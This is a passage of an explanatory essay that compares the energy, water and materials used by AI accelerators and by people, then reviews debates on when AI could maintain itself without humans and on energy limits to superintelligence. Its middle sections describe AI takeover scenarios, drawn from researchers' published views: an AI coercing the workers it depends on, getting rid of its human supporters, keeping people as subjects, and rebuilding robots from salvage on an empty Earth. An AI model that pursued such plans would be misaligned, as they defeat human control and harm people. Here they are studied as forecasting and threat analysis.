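Manufacturing, transporting and disposing of the card takes energy equivalent to 20 watts averaged over its three-year life, which is also the power of a human brain. During training, the card draws 400 watts of electricity, and French power stations use nearly 1,300 watts of fuel to supply it, so this embodied energy is only 1.6% of the card's lifetime energy. A card that answers users' requests draws about 125 watts on average, which raises the share to 4.8%. If the owner replaced the card after one year, its embodied energy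 would be equivalent to 60 watts.

These figures leave out the server and the building. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted both in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, which covers five of Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). They used Google's manufacturing data and measured the chips' electricity use in its data centres. Only about half of the embodied emissions came from the TPUs, and the rest came from the buildings and the computers that control the chips. Energy may not divide in the same way, but including the server and the building would probably about double the 20 watts for an A100.

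The table compares embodied emissions with total lifetime emissions. The A100 figures cover only the card over three years, while the TPU figures also include the computer and building and cover six years.

| Accelerator and use | Embodied emissions (kg CO₂e) | Share of lifetime emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A100, training GPT-4 in Iowa | about 140 | 3% |
| A100, training in France | 142 | 11% |
| A100, answering requests in the US | 145 | 7% |
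| A100, answering requests in France | 142 | 29% |
| TPU v5p, local electricity | 1,101 | 9% |
| TPU v5p, after clean-power purchases | 1,101 | 20% |
| TPU v6e, local electricity | 692 | 11% |
| TPU v6e, after clean-power purchases | 692 | 24% |

Manufacturing's share of emissions varies mainly with the source of the electricity. French power is largely nuclear, so running a card there emits little and manufacturing makes up more of the total. Google's accounting also raises manufacturing's share. The local grids that supplied its data centres in 2023 emitted 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, but Google counts only 135 after subtracting the clean power it bought, some of which was generated at other times or places.

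*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) models 174 NVIDIA cards released between 2013 and 2024 and estimates that the emissions from making one card rose from about 50 to about 200 kilograms. Its estimate for the H100 is 225 kilograms, while NVIDIA's own figure works out at 164. These totals are fairly close, but the estimates for individual parts differ widely. The paper attributes 176 kilograms to memory and 16 to the processor, compared with NVIDIA's 68 and 42. The model assumes that memory has not become denser and that finer circuits don't raise emissions per square centimetre. Both assumptions are wrong, but the resulting errors partly cancel out. The paper also finds that metal depletion per card has stayed nearly constant, but the model assigns every card the same amount for everything except the processor and memory, and that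 amount makes up almost the whole result.

Each new card also does much more work. From the TPU v4i of 2020 to the v6e of 2024, embodied emissions per chip rose by 79%, but embodied emissions per operation fell by two-thirds. NVIDIA reports 24% lower embodied emissions for large AI workloads on the B200 than on the H100, although making the B200 board produces 73% more emissions.

Growth in sales has outweighed this improvement. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases (range 430,000 to 1,074,000). That is only about 0.001% of the world's emissions. Their figures imply sales of roughly 3 million cards. If each contained as much copper as an A100, they would have used about 0.02% of the copper mined in a year.

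### Water and toxic pollution

Carbon figures miss some of the harm from manufacture. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues attribute 94% of the cancer-related toxicity of GPT-4's training to making the cards, along with 81% of the freshwater nutrient pollution and 71% of the depletion of minerals and metals. The copper heat sink causes 91% of the cancer-related toxicity from manufacture, because mining and smelting copper release toxic by-products. Making the cards also releases gases that damage the ozone layer. These figures are calculations of potential harm rather than counts of actual disease.

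A large share of an impact may still matter little if the total is small. Lees-Perasso and colleagues compare the impact of one year of an A100's life with one person's equal share of what the planet can sustainably absorb or supply in a year. For a card used for training in France, the climate effect is 50% of that share, fine-particle pollution 78%, metal depletion 9% and cancer-related toxicity 2.4%. By this measure, most of the damage still comes from electricity. But a global average doesn't show where the harm occurs. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues note that toxic metals in soil and water near many African mines far exceed drinking-water limits, so people who never use AI may bear much of the harm.

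Water use is more evenly divided between making the card and running it. Lees-Perasso and colleagues estimate that making it uses 60 cubic metres, while running it for three years uses 185 if it trains models or 58 if it answers requests. They adjust these volumes for water scarcity and leave out disposal because the data contained errors.

A developer's footprint estimate can include far more than the GPU. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers the training and first 18 months of use of its Large 2 model, including server manufacturing. The totals are 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral had to approximate the footprint of making the GPUs, which it describes as a significant part of the total.

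### The material needs of a person

A 64-kilogram person weighs as much as two B200 boards. About 96% of the body is oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, which it gets from food, water and air. It contains about a tenth of a gram of copper, so one A100 has as much copper as nearly 14,000 people. The body heals wounds and constantly replaces its skin, blood and gut lining, and most of its neurons last a lifetime. Someone who starts work at 20 can work for 40 years or more, while the studies above assume that an accelerator lasts between one and six years.

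At 100 watts, a person needs about 3.2 gigajoules of food energy a year, nearly twice the fuel energy used to make an A100. By the American rule of thumb, producing food takes ten times as much fuel energy as the food contains. At that ratio, feeding one person for 19 days takes as much fuel as making the card.

Food also takes a lot of land. The world has about 4.8 billion hectares of farmland, or 0.6 hectares per person, which is nearly the size of a football pitch. About a third is cropland and the rest is pasture, much of it unsuitable for crops. People who eat little meat need much less land. A solar farm averages roughly 5 to 10 watts per square metre over the year, so 40 to 80 square metres could power a 400-watt accelerator. That is about one-hundredth of a person's share of farmland.

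A person drinks about a cubic metre of water a year, but the world withdraws roughly 500 cubic metres per person from rivers, lakes and wells, about 70% of it for farming. The water that Mistral counted for Large 2 equals a year's withdrawals for about 560 people, though much of what people withdraw flows back afterwards.

Housing, roads, schools, hospitals and everything else raise the material total to about 13 tonnes per person a year, including fuel and crops. Like an American's total energy use, this is an upper bound on what is needed to support a thinking person. The world mines about 2.8 kilograms of copper per person each year, or 57 kilograms over a 20-year upbringing. The cards that GPT-4's training used up therefore contain as much copper as the 20-year shares of about 55 people.

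A person's embodied energy can be spread over their working life, as a card's can be over its hours of operation. As calculated in the previous section, growing up takes 219 watt-hours for each later hour of work, counting only the body. The embodied energy of an A100 is about 20 watt-hours for each hour of operation, counting only the card. Upbringing makes up about a third of the energy a body uses by age 60, compared with 1.6% for the manufacture, transport and disposal of a card used for training.

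Schooling, medicine and chip design take relatively little material but a great deal of people's time, which kilograms and joules don't measure.

### Why kilograms and joules can't rank them

A kilogram of one material can be much harder to obtain than a kilogram of another. Copper ore typically contains less than 1% copper, so the copper in an A100 takes well over 100 kilograms of ore. Life-cycle assessments try to account for scarcity by weighting each material against antimony, a fairly scarce metal. In Mistral AI's weights, a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony and a kilogram of copper as 0.000000161 kilograms, so gold's weight is nearly 15 million times copper's.

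But the weights are disputable. Under Mistral's weights, the 0.04 grams of gold in an A100 count about 450 times as much as its 1.4 kilograms of copper. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues used a different set and concluded that copper in the heat sink was the main cause of metal depletion. The choice of weights therefore affects whether a designer trying to reduce the card's metal depletion would cut gold or copper.

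Materials also differ in whether they can be reused. Recyclers can melt down copper repeatedly without degrading it, while fuel can be burnt only once. Farms can return the nutrients in food waste and manure to the soil, but much of the nitrogen and phosphorus in fertiliser washes into rivers. Comparing joules has the same problem as comparing kilograms, since sunlight on a pasture and electricity in a chip factory have very different alternative uses.

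Concentration of supply may be the most important difference, though it hardly affects either total. If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped, the supply of new leading accelerators would mostly stop within months, however much copper and electricity were available, though existing ones would keep running until they wore out. Farmers in nearly every country can grow food, and a poor harvest in one region rarely stops production elsewhere. Food production does have bottlenecks, since roughly half of humanity depends on crops grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and Morocco and Western Sahara hold about 70% of the world's known phosphate reserves.

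## Whether machines could maintain and reproduce themselves

Humans could survive those bottlenecks, though in smaller numbers, as they did before synthetic fertiliser existed. They can find food, water and shelter in most of the world, and they can reproduce. Machine intelligence depends on a long chain of mines, chip factories and power plants, and on the skilled people who run them. Some people therefore argue that an AI that got rid of the people supporting it would soon fail too.

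Machines almost certainly cannot maintain and reproduce themselves without humans today. If everyone died tomorrow, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and no existing robots could restart them. But people disagree widely about how long machines will remain dependent on humans.

### What self-sufficiency requires

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need the right machines already in place as well as the right skills, so AI systems that knew how to run a power station but had no robots there would not qualify.

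In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that such a population would have to use robots to repair and eventually replace the power plants, buildings and chips that it runs on. At first it could multiply by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that it would need robots to mine quartz, make chips, and build data centres and power stations. To last for centuries, it would also have to replace materials that ran out, cope with its own pollution and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

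The AI wouldn't have to do all this well. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major industry today would cut its output to zero. Cotra defines *adequacy* as the point at which machines alone could produce anything at all, *parity* as the point at which losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* as the point at which output would rise if the people left. Self-sufficiency requires little more than adequacy, but in every industry that AI depends on.

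### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. They compared their reasons in the magazine *Asterisk*, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

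One disagreement is about whether robots can match human hands. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of cameras.

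Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their AI than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. Recent tests give her some support. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in July 2026 a robot with multi-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag, and only 36% of attempts to screw a bulb in. DeepMind released a better model in November. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rose from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Unless DeepMind also changed the robots, poor control must have caused many of the earlier failures, because the new model is software.

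Lee cares at least as much about energy use, reliability and repair. He describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. Six years before the debate, Lee visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and wrote that the robots seemed about to spread everywhere. They still haven't, though they needed no technical breakthrough. He suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held them back.

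Repair matters even more without people, because the robots have to make their own replacements. Let H be the hours that an average robot works before it wears out, and h the hours of robot work needed to replace it, including its share of mining, chipmaking, power supply and repairs. The population can grow only if

H > h

A robot that lasts a week can work for at most 168 hours. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026), so it could do the equivalent of 17 to 56 hours of human work. That is almost certainly too little to make another robot starting from ore. A robot that lasted ten years could do the equivalent of 9,000 to 29,000 hours, which might well be enough.

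How long robots last also affects how many there could be. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production every year, they would make about 10 million in ten years. That could be enough, since Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions. But if each robot lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working at the end of the ten years. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion robots, which he thinks would take 10 to 20 years to build once a good prototype existed.

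### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough to run a chip factory. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he argues, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook.

Cotra gives two replies. First, companies could train AI on this work while the experts are still there, and they have good reason to, because demand for AI chips already strains TSMC. Second, AI systems might become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automation would be so profitable. He expects chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining workers are there largely because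 machines break in unusual ways.

Trial and error also takes time. If restarting production took decades, most of the computers running the AI could fail first, even if many chips outlasted the one to six years that life-cycle studies assume. Cotra's forecast therefore depends on companies automating chip production before the experts disappear, or on AI that learns much faster than people.

Collier points out that chip factories also depend on thousands of components from other industries, where the reward for automating each job is smaller. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time. Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, which could be very profitable without ever making the AI self-sufficient.

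### How many people AI needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, though neither has counted them. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes.

She suggests that a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots might eventually be enough. The people could be unskilled, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI told them what to do. Lee thinks such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would still need tens of millions of people. These people couldn't all work from one central place, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile when its machines fail, and others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

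Other forecasters expect a similar stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Rodriguez interviewed, describes superintelligent AI coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a progression from AI-directed human labour to fully automated robot factories and then to nanotechnology, and argues that AI-directed human labour alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If so, AI could still need human physical labour well after it stopped needing human expertise.

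### Robots in factories in 2026

Several companies have recently tested humanoid robots on production lines. *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (The Next Web, 2026) covers a wheeled robot that moved plastic storage boxes. *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* (Christa) describes a humanoid robot that Xiaomi uses to make cars. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) reports on a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The other results in the table come from Epoch AI's review.

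| Robot | Task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz, November | Picking metal brackets from bins and sorting them for the line | 96% | Not disclosed |
| Humanoid at Xiaomi | Work at one assembly station | 90.2% in March, later 98% | 76 seconds a cycle in March |
| HMND 01 Alpha at Siemens, April | Moving storage boxes | Over 90% | 60 an hour for more than eight hours |
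| Humanoids at CATL, a battery maker | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | About human speed |
| Figure's humanoid, in a demonstration | Turning and sorting parcels | 95% | A quarter of a worker's speed |
| Specialised robots in warehouses | Picking goods and unloading boxes | Over 99% | Near human speed or faster |

In March, Xiaomi's robot ran about 142 cycles in three hours and failed about 14 times. At a 98% success rate, it would fail about three times in the same period, compared with one or two for a person. This is fast progress for a few months.

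But the rates are for single tasks, and errors accumulate over a longer job. If a job has 20 steps and a robot completes each one correctly 96% of the time, it completes all 20 without an error only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 98%. A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes doesn't need such high rates, and Figure's parcel sorter recovered from most of its difficulties.

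People also still do the work these robots can't. Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Both fit Lee's prediction that companies will automate nearly all of a job and keep someone for the rest. Few of the robots in Epoch AI's review had shown they could do the same task with unfamiliar objects or in a new place, as a robot repairing a power station would constantly have to.

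Humanoids may not be the best choice for factories. In August 2026, a BMW manager said the humanoids the company was testing were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong of MIT called such robots a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. Lee treats the number of humanoids as an early warning. If companies mostly bought specialised machines, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

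### Starting again from salvage

An AI might not need to keep the whole industrial economy running. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes imagines an otherwise empty Earth with one AI server, a solar cell and a remotely controlled robot. The robot builds a crude second robot from salvaged car parts, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling. Ten doublings would give about 1,000 robots, and twenty about a million.

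The robots' bodies could be crude, but each robot also needs computing power to control it. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming GPU from 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. If each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs, he thinks the scenario would be basically unworkable. The table covers both cases, assuming 700 watts per GPU and a solar farm that averages 5 to 10 watts per square metre.

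| | One GPU per robot | 10,000 GPUs per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Power for one robot's mind | 700 W | 7 MW |
| Solar farm for one robot's mind | 70 to 140 square metres | 70 to 140 hectares |
| GPUs for 1,000 robots | 1,000 | 10 million |
| GPUs for a million robots | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Power for a million robots' minds | 0.7 GW | 7 TW |

NVIDIA sold roughly 3 million AI cards in the year to September 2024. Those cards could run 3 million robots in one case and 300 in the other. The 7 terawatts in the last row is more than Cannell's figure for all the world's power.

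Expert estimates span the range between these cases. Byrnes's gaming GPU performs 83 trillion FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a robot would need 12 such GPUs. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 3,600 GPUs. Byrnes thinks that forecast is at least 3,000 times too high.

Robots would each need less computing hardware if they shared it. Byrnes notes that one AI might run several robots if a simpler program handled basic movements and left only the difficult decisions to the AI. Robots could also share a model's parameters through batching. On Cannell's estimate for a brain-sized network, the first robot would need about 1,000 GPUs, but the same GPUs could also run the next 999. This makes it much harder to start from a single server but much easier to expand later.

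Even in the favourable case, salvage only postpones the problem of making chips. If a GPU lasts three years, a robot that needs 10,000 of them uses up about nine a day. A million robots that need only one each would use up 3 million salvaged GPUs in about nine years. In that time they would have to rebuild enough of the semiconductor industry to make replacements, which Lee suspects could take people decades without the experts. Byrnes doesn't try to settle whether the robots could do this with improvised equipment.

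### Whether AI would keep people because they are efficient

Some people argue that an AI that used resources efficiently would have no reason to remove humans, even if it could replace them. They give the example of a rainforest, where a robot needs cooling, sealed joints, regular cleaning and a reliable supply of power, while heat, damp, insects and falling trees keep damaging its equipment. A person can eat local food, recover from injuries and raise children who learn to live in the same place. The same argument applies to swamps, mountains and disaster zones. Its supporters add that people are already everywhere and good at odd, local jobs, so an AI could learn about the world with fewer resources through them than by sending robots.

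The argument is right about repair and infrastructure, but less clearly right about energy and land. A person uses about 1.1 kilowatts, including the fuel for American-style food production, although people who grow food by hand use much less. In Byrnes's one-GPU case, a robot's mind uses 0.7 kilowatts and its motors need some more, so its total is roughly comparable to the person's. The robot's solar farm also needs far less land than growing the person's food. If a robot needed 10,000 GPUs, the person would use far less energy and land.

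People also multiply slowly. Even a fast-growing human population takes around 20 years to double, and each child needs many years of care before starting work. An AI trying to expand quickly might prefer robots that break down often but that factories can make by the million. It could also avoid the rainforest, or clear it and build roads, as people often do to reach the minerals underneath.

The human advantage may not last either. Engineers can't build a machine that turns grass and water into milk and copies of itself, as a cow does, but that may only reflect the current state of technology. Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient through biology before robotics, by designing tiny semi-biological machines. Her newsletter describes bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee is more doubtful. Aeroplanes outperform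 birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch, so he thinks machines that heal and grow might take decades of research. Such machines would have most of the advantages that the rainforest argument attributes to people.

Even a lasting advantage would protect only as many people as the AI had work for, and it wouldn't make them free or well treated. Farmers keep cattle because cattle turn grass into food efficiently, and then slaughter them. Byrnes discusses a version of the argument, which he doesn't believe, in which AI keeps humans as slaves or subjects because their brains are such good machines. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with a life of following instructions through an earpiece.

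Whether people could refuse to work for an AI depends partly on how many of them it needs. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work. An AI that depended on tens of millions of people in many countries would struggle to coerce them all, and a large strike could shut it down. Cotra warns that an AI that needed only a few thousand people could coerce them or find enough willing helpers.

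## Arguments that energy makes advanced AI infeasible

People who debate whether machines could be self-sufficient assume that AI able to do most human work can exist. Some scientists and engineers doubt this, because they think such a machine would need more power than anyone could supply. But the most extreme estimates are for simulating a brain in biological detail, which no leading AI system does. On more plausible assumptions, a machine with one person's abilities would need about 100 kilowatts at most, and a large data centre could run many of them. Energy is a more serious limit on how many such machines could run at once, and on how long companies can keep building bigger ones.

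### An equation for superintelligence

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, made the argument in its most explicit form in 2023. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, they estimate the power needed by a superintelligence, meaning a machine significantly more intelligent than people. Their equation is

E = B × f × G × s

Here B is the power of one brain, which the paper sets at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs for the same thinking, which it sets at 2.7 × 10¹³. G is the number of brains the machine has to match. The paper uses 8 billion, the world's population, on the grounds that human achievements are collective, and also tries a more optimistic value of 1. Finally, s is how many times the machine has to surpass those brains. The paper sets it at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third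 the size of a human's, and people often compare a superintelligence's advantage over us with our advantage over apes.

For one brain: 12 × (2.7 × 10¹³) × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts

For all of humanity: 12 × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts

The first result is about 800 times the 1.2 × 10¹² watts that the United States could generate in 2022, and the second is about 2% of the Sun's total output. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current kinds of computer, though they think a machine built from organic molecules might be superintelligent.

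Nearly all of this comes from f, which they derived from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in detail, down to some of its molecules. A simulation of 10 million neurons of mouse cortex drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives 2.7 megawatts for a whole mouse brain and 2.7 gigawatts for a human one. They divided the human figure by 12 watts, then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran that many times slower than a real brain.

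Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, not the paper's 9 × 10⁸. Multiplying the correct figure by the 28,800 seconds in eight hours makes f about 6.5 × 10¹², roughly a quarter of the published value. The one-brain result falls to 2.3 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is still nearly 200 times American capacity, so the mistake doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

A more important feature of the equation is that the brain's power cancels out. It appears once as B and again in the denominator of f, which leaves

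E = (2.7 × 10⁹ watts) × 28,800 × G × s

The equation would give the same answer if a brain used 12 kilowatts, so the efficiency factor, despite its name, is no evidence of how much power a superintelligence needs. The equation gives the power needed to run this simulation at full speed, multiplied by G and s. It applies to AI only if a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computing as the simulation.

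### Whether equal intelligence needs equal detail

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but they think it would still have to do just as much computing. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car pulls it. They rule out clever programs as a way to reduce that computing, and they don't accept success at limited tasks such as writing text as evidence of human-level intelligence. They consider their value of f a lower bound, because the simulation leaves out learning, many chemical signals and much of what happens inside each cell.

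The comparison with a cart is weak. Friction and distance determine how much work it takes to move a cart, but no known law determines how many operations it takes to answer a question. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for each bit erased, but different methods of reaching the same answer can erase very different numbers of bits.

Steven Byrnes gives a better analogy in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator multiplying them, down to its thousands of transistors and wires, but this takes orders of magnitude more work. Simulating the calculator in more detail would take even longer without making multiplication any harder. For the same reason, f isn't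 a lower bound for intelligence just because the Blue Brain simulation leaves out details.

In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to get his program to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is 1,000 times faster. Yet in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games with less exact imitations, which sometimes needed a fix for a particular game. Another program simulates every transistor of very old games, and in 2011 it couldn't run even Pong, from 1972, at normal speed on the fastest PCs.

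These examples don't settle how much of the brain's detail matters. Programmers know what a console is supposed to do, while neuroscientists don't know which processes in a neuron contribute to thought. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, cite a study in which it took an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the signals of one common type of neuron. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron "decides" whether to fire much more often than it fires. Their estimate for the whole brain is therefore between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵. But this too is mainly an estimate of what it takes to imitate neurons, and a different method might need much less computation.

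Stiefel and Coggan allow that leaving out biological detail could make a machine 1,000 times more efficient, but say this wouldn't solve the problem. It would nearly solve it for a single brain, since even their uncorrected result would fall to 0.97 terawatts, less than American capacity, and the corrected one to 0.23 terawatts.

### The equation with other numbers

The equation gives very different results if the simulation is replaced with other estimates of the computing needed to match a brain. If N is the number of FLOP/s needed and η is the number of FLOP a computer does per joule,

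E = (N / η) × G × s

The Blue Brain computer took eight hours at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Simulating a whole human brain in real time at the same computation per neuron would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, or 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate. The computer did 5 billion FLOP per joule, about 1/200 of the trillion that Sharma considers realistic for 2026. The table uses Sharma's figure in all but the first and last rows, and keeps s at 3.

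| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Power, G = 1 | Power, G = 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain simulation, original computer | 4 × 10²³ | 230 TW | 2 × 10¹² TW |
| Blue Brain simulation, 2026 chips | 4 × 10²³ | 1.3 TW | 10¹⁰ TW |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 0.3 to 3 GW | 2.4 to 24 million TW |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10¹⁷ | 300 kW | 2,400 TW |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 3 kW | 24 TW |
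| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 300 W | 2.4 TW |
| Programming agent, from usage records | – | 70 W to 1.8 kW | 0.6 to 15 TW |

The last row uses the records of the engineer who worked with Claude Code for ten weeks. The two estimates of the agent's energy use are 0.19 and 4.9 kilowatt-hours per working day, or an average of 24 and 610 watts over eight hours. The comparison rests on the generous assumption that the agent did as much work as the engineer.

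The power needed to match a single brain exceeds American generating capacity only in the first two rows. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre could run a machine that matched one brain even at the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, but the machine would have little power left to surpass it.

The 8-billion column depends on a doubtful assumption. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge that ten people working together don't produce ten times as much as one person, but still multiply by the whole population. Most people aren't working on the same problem, and a company doesn't need to match everyone's thinking at once to build a machine that does science better than any person. The column is more useful as an estimate of the power needed to replace all human thought. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that would take about five times Cannell's upper figure of 5 terawatts for the world's power.

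### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a 2023 gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a PC sold in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By human level, he means as good as John von Neumann at inventing science and technology. He assumes that programmers have had about three years to improve the software after discovering how to build such a system.

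His estimate starts with 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ impulses crossing the brain's synapses each second, at about 1 FLOP each. He thinks a program that used the brain's methods directly, without simulating neurons, might need 100 times less, though he admits he doesn't justify this number. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. The PC's graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

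Memory is a weaker part of the case. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He guessed that a compressed GPT-3 would be 100 gigabytes and hold 100 times as much knowledge of language and facts as a person, whose share would therefore be 1 gigabyte. He also guessed that this knowledge occupies about a tenth of the brain's outer layer. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so a single card might not be enough. Byrnes kept his probabilities the same because he expects researchers to find ways around a memory shortage.

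Cannell raised a related objection in the comments. The brain's connections are sparse, whereas a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of numbers. He calculated that a network with 10¹⁴ synapses would have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, while an RTX 4090 can read 10¹². One such network would therefore need about 100 cards, which greatly affects who could own it but has little bearing on whether it could exist. At about 450 watts each, the cards would draw 45 kilowatts.

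Byrnes himself worries most that researchers will miss an important principle of intelligence and make up for it with orders of magnitude more computing. This is quite possible, since current language models already need far more text than people do to learn a language.

### What the power would cost

In the same comments, Byrnes explains why he doesn't think energy efficiency matters much. If a machine used 1,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain, it would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs

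20 kW × $0.10 per kWh = $2 an hour

Cannell's 100 cards would use about $4.50 of electricity an hour, which is well below the minimum wage in many rich countries. Cooling would add a little.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and the hardware costs much more. Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre comes to about $8.5 billion a year if the cost of building and equipping it is spread over five years. That is about 97 cents for every kilowatt-hour the site could use. At that rate, a 20-kilowatt machine would cost about $19 an hour, which is less than many skilled workers earn.

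The same calculation gives a rough limit for cheap AI. At 97 cents per kilowatt-hour, $25 an hour pays for 26 kilowatts, or 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at Sharma's rate. That is 26 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but a quarter of the top of his plausible range. If human-level AI needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would cost nearly $100 an hour with 2026 hardware, which is too expensive for most jobs, but companies could still use it for valuable research.

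### Ten steps to 0.4%

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked on it at OpenAI, wrote their paper for a forecasting contest. They think a transformative form of human-level AI is fairly likely by 2100, but they ask whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and whether companies will have deployed it on a large scale by then. They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are met.

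| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
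| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

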